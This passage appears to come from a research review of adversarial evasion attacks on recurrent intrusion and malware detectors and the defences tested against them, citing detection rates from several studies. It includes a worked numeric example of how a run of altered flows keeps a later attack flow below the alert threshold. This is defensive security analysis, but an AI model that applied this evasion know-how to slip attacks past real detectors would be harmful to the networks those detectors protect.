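Adversarial training did much worse in malware detection. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested it on an LSTM that reads a program's requests to the operating system, 140 at a time. Their attacker could insert harmless requests but not remove any. Without a defence, the LSTM missed all the altered programs when the attacker knew the model. After adversarial training, it caught 48% of altered programs when the attacker did not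 account for the retraining, but only 11% when the attacker computed the changes on the retrained model.

Several differences between the two studies could explain this. Hartl and colleagues kept recomputing the altered flows during training, while Rosenberg and colleagues added 14,000 altered programs once. The malware attacker also had more freedom, since it could insert up to 93 of the 140 requests in a window.

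*Evaluation of Adversarial Training on Different Types of Neural Networks* (2020) compares fully connected, convolutional and recurrent intrusion detectors on UNSW-NB15 and NSL-KDD. Based on thirty retrained models, it concludes that adversarial training benefits all three types. The result for recurrent networks provides little evidence about memory, at least on NSL-KDD, where the order of the traffic is doubtful.

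### Altered flows and altered sequences

Hartl and colleagues' training covers memory within a flow, because they alter all of the attacker's packets in a flow together. A detector that reads a window of eight flows also needs training on windows with several altered flows, because the worst change to the window may involve more than one. Training on single altered flows leaves the other seven unchanged.

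The simplified detector, with its alert threshold of 0.5, shows what such training could miss. Suppose an altered flow scores −0.1 and an unaltered attack flow scores 0.6. After one altered flow, the state is −0.1, and the attack flow raises it to 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.6 = 0.52, which triggers an alert. After two, the state is −0.18, and the attack flow raises it only to 0.46, which does not. If each training window had only one altered flow, the detector would already catch the unaltered attack flow, so training would have no mistake on that flow to correct.

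Single-flow training might still help indirectly by teaching this detector to give every altered flow a high score. Altered flows would then raise the state instead of lowering it, and a run of them would be easier to catch. But a real LSTM's state has hundreds of numbers, so the LSTM could label an altered flow as an attack while that flow still made later attacks look normal.

Liu and colleagues did not test a defence against their next moment attack. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether training a detector on single altered flows, or on whole altered windows, protects it against altered windows.

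### Defences designed for sequences

Rosenberg and colleagues also tested defences that use the sequence of requests. One, sequence squeezing, substitutes a single representative request for requests that do similar things. The LSTM classifies both the original and squeezed sequences, and a large difference between the two scores suggests that someone has altered the program. Another defence looks for adversarial signatures, short runs of requests that appear only in altered programs.

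They also averaged the scores of nine LSTMs. In one version, all nine read the same window. In another, each LSTM's window started ten requests after the previous one's, so an inserted request fell at a different position in each window or outside it. The table shows the share of altered programs that each defence caught.

| Defence | Attacker knows the LSTM | Attacker uses a surrogate | Attacker also knows the defence |
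|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 48.3% | 12.4% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial signatures | 75.4% | 75.4% | 11.7% |
| Nine LSTMs, same window | 47.9% | 73.0% | 19.7% |
| Nine LSTMs, staggered windows | 86.3% | 56.8% | 22.7% |
| Sequence squeezing | 87.0% | 48.6% | 38.8% |

Every defence looked useful against at least one attacker who was unaware of it. Even the best defence, sequence squeezing, missed about three in five altered programs when the attacker knew about the defence. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that a defence an informed attacker can weaken is still better than none, because it stops simpler attacks and takes effort to get around.

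Of these defences, staggering the windows most directly changes the contents of each model's memory. It raised detection from 48% to 86% against an attacker who knew the LSTM, but lowered it from 73% to 57% against one who used a surrogate. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples that transfer differ in some way from those that don't, but they leave the question to later work. A similar defence would be possible for windows of network flows, though nobody seems to have tested one.

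### Tiki-Taka

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras tested three defences, together called Tiki-Taka, on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a C-LSTM, which has convolutional layers followed by two LSTM layers. The C-LSTM's layers run across the features of a single flow, so its results don't show how well the defences work on detectors that remember past traffic.

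Five published attacks altered 50,000 malicious flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, based only on whether the detector labelled each submitted flow normal. They could change 22 features, mostly related to timing, by at most 20% each.

The first defence, model voting, lets a flow pass only if all three detectors label it normal. The second, ensemble adversarial training, retrains each detector on altered flows crafted using all three. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when the detectors had only two labels, normal and attack.

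| Attack | C-LSTM, no defence | Vote of three detectors | Retrained C-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 35.2% | 13.9% | 20.7% |
| Opt-Attack | 23.6% | 9.7% | 18.4% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 35.7% | 12.1% | 20.7% |
| Boundary | 35.0% | 8.0% | 20.7% |
| NES | 6.3% | 11.2% | 18.8% |

Both defences helped against the first four attacks. NES, which estimates the gradient from the detector's outputs, succeeded on 11.2% of the flows against the vote but only 6.3% against the C-LSTM alone. Any flow that passes the vote must also pass the C-LSTM, so the vote can't be easier to fool, and at least 11.2% of the flows could be altered to fool the C-LSTM. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attack searched badly.

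When the detectors had to name one of 14 kinds of attack or label the flow normal, the C-LSTM was the hardest of the three to fool. The attacks succeeded against it 14.0% of the time on average, and 13.4% against the vote. Voting helps most when the detectors make different mistakes, and it added almost nothing here because 90% of the altered flows that fooled the C-LSTM also fooled the fully connected network and 89% also fooled the convolutional one. Only 40% of the flows that fooled the fully connected network, and 30% of those that fooled the convolutional one, also fooled the C-LSTM.

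Zhang and colleagues also tested the retrained C-LSTM on the altered flows that had fooled the original. About 48% still passed in the two-label test and 38% in the 15-label test. Retraining slightly increased false alarms. In the two-label test, the share of the C-LSTM's alerts that were correct fell from 96.7% to 95.3%.

The third defence, query detection, is meant to catch an attacker who keeps submitting slightly different versions of the same flow. It stores up to 500 recent flows from each address and raises an alarm when a new flow is too similar to 200 of them. The alarm usually came at the 201st flow, the earliest the rule allows. With query detection added to retraining, four of the five attacks succeeded against the C-LSTM about 6% of the time and the fifth never did. Most of these successes needed only one query, so the detector had already missed the unaltered flow. Many were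 infiltration flows, which were hard for all three detectors to recognise.

Query detection stores each sender's queries separately from the classifier. It does not protect against an attacker who works out the changes on a surrogate model, because that attacker does not need to send repeated queries. Zhang and colleagues chose a large store in case an attacker mixed dissimilar traffic into the queries, but they do not report testing such an attack.

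### Shortening or resetting the memory

If altered flows can influence later verdicts, a detector could limit the damage by forgetting them sooner. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) gives a mathematical guarantee of robustness for models that read a fixed number of recent inputs. An altered input can affect a verdict only while it is in the window, and the analysis suggests that smaller windows are provably more robust. The experiments used convolutional networks and did not involve intrusion detection.

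Forgetting sooner can also make a detector miss slow attacks. If an attack sends flows that each score 0.15, the simplified detector's state rises to 0.15, 0.27, 0.37, 0.44 and 0.504, so the fifth flow triggers an alert. A detector that reset its state after every four flows would never catch this attack. The reset would erase the evidence from earlier attack flows as well as the benefit to the attacker of earlier altered flows.

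Some evidence suggests that resetting would weaken the detection of slow attacks, though none of it comes from a test of resetting as a defence. El Mahdaouy and colleagues report that LSTMs have improved the detection of attacks with a pattern over time, even in tests that keep future traffic out of the training data. Moczkodan and Ragab's LSTM did worse with windows of five flows than with windows of 20. Neither study measured how much detection of slow attacks a detector would lose for a given gain in robustness, and no other published work seems to have done so.

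Memory can also make the attacker's task harder. Zizzo and colleagues, who attacked an LSTM at a water-treatment plant, point out that an attacker who can't predict the plant's behaviour can only make each reading look as normal as possible when it arrives. When a later reading gives the attack away, the attacker can no longer change the earlier ones. They note that an attacker doesn't need to predict the plant's behaviour to evade a detector that judges each reading separately.

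### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Maseno and colleagues also tested a defence in 2026 on the LSTM and the GRU that they attacked. They used SHAP explanations, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a verdict, and found that altering the traffic changed the explanations as well as the verdicts. A second model trained to recognise these changes did better than a fixed rule. In larger tests, the explanations still helped to identify altered traffic, but not perfectly. The study describes no attack designed to fool the detector while keeping the explanations stable.

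*An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* (2025) deals more directly with memory. Its model learns only from the critical parts of a sequence of program behaviour and filters out the rest, including fragments that an attacker has inserted. It withstood inserted fragments of normal behaviour better than the models it was compared with. But those fragments came from a generator trained on normal sequences, not from an attack aimed at the filter. An attacker who knew which parts the filter keeps might be able to insert fragments that pass through it.

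For detectors without recurrence, *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes two methods that check the gaps between packets for signs of alteration. Both performed well, but the evaluation used only one family of FGSM-based attacks and assumed the attacker didn't know about the defences. The altered traffic lost some of its effect when the researchers saved it as a packet capture and read it back, though one method still detected it well.
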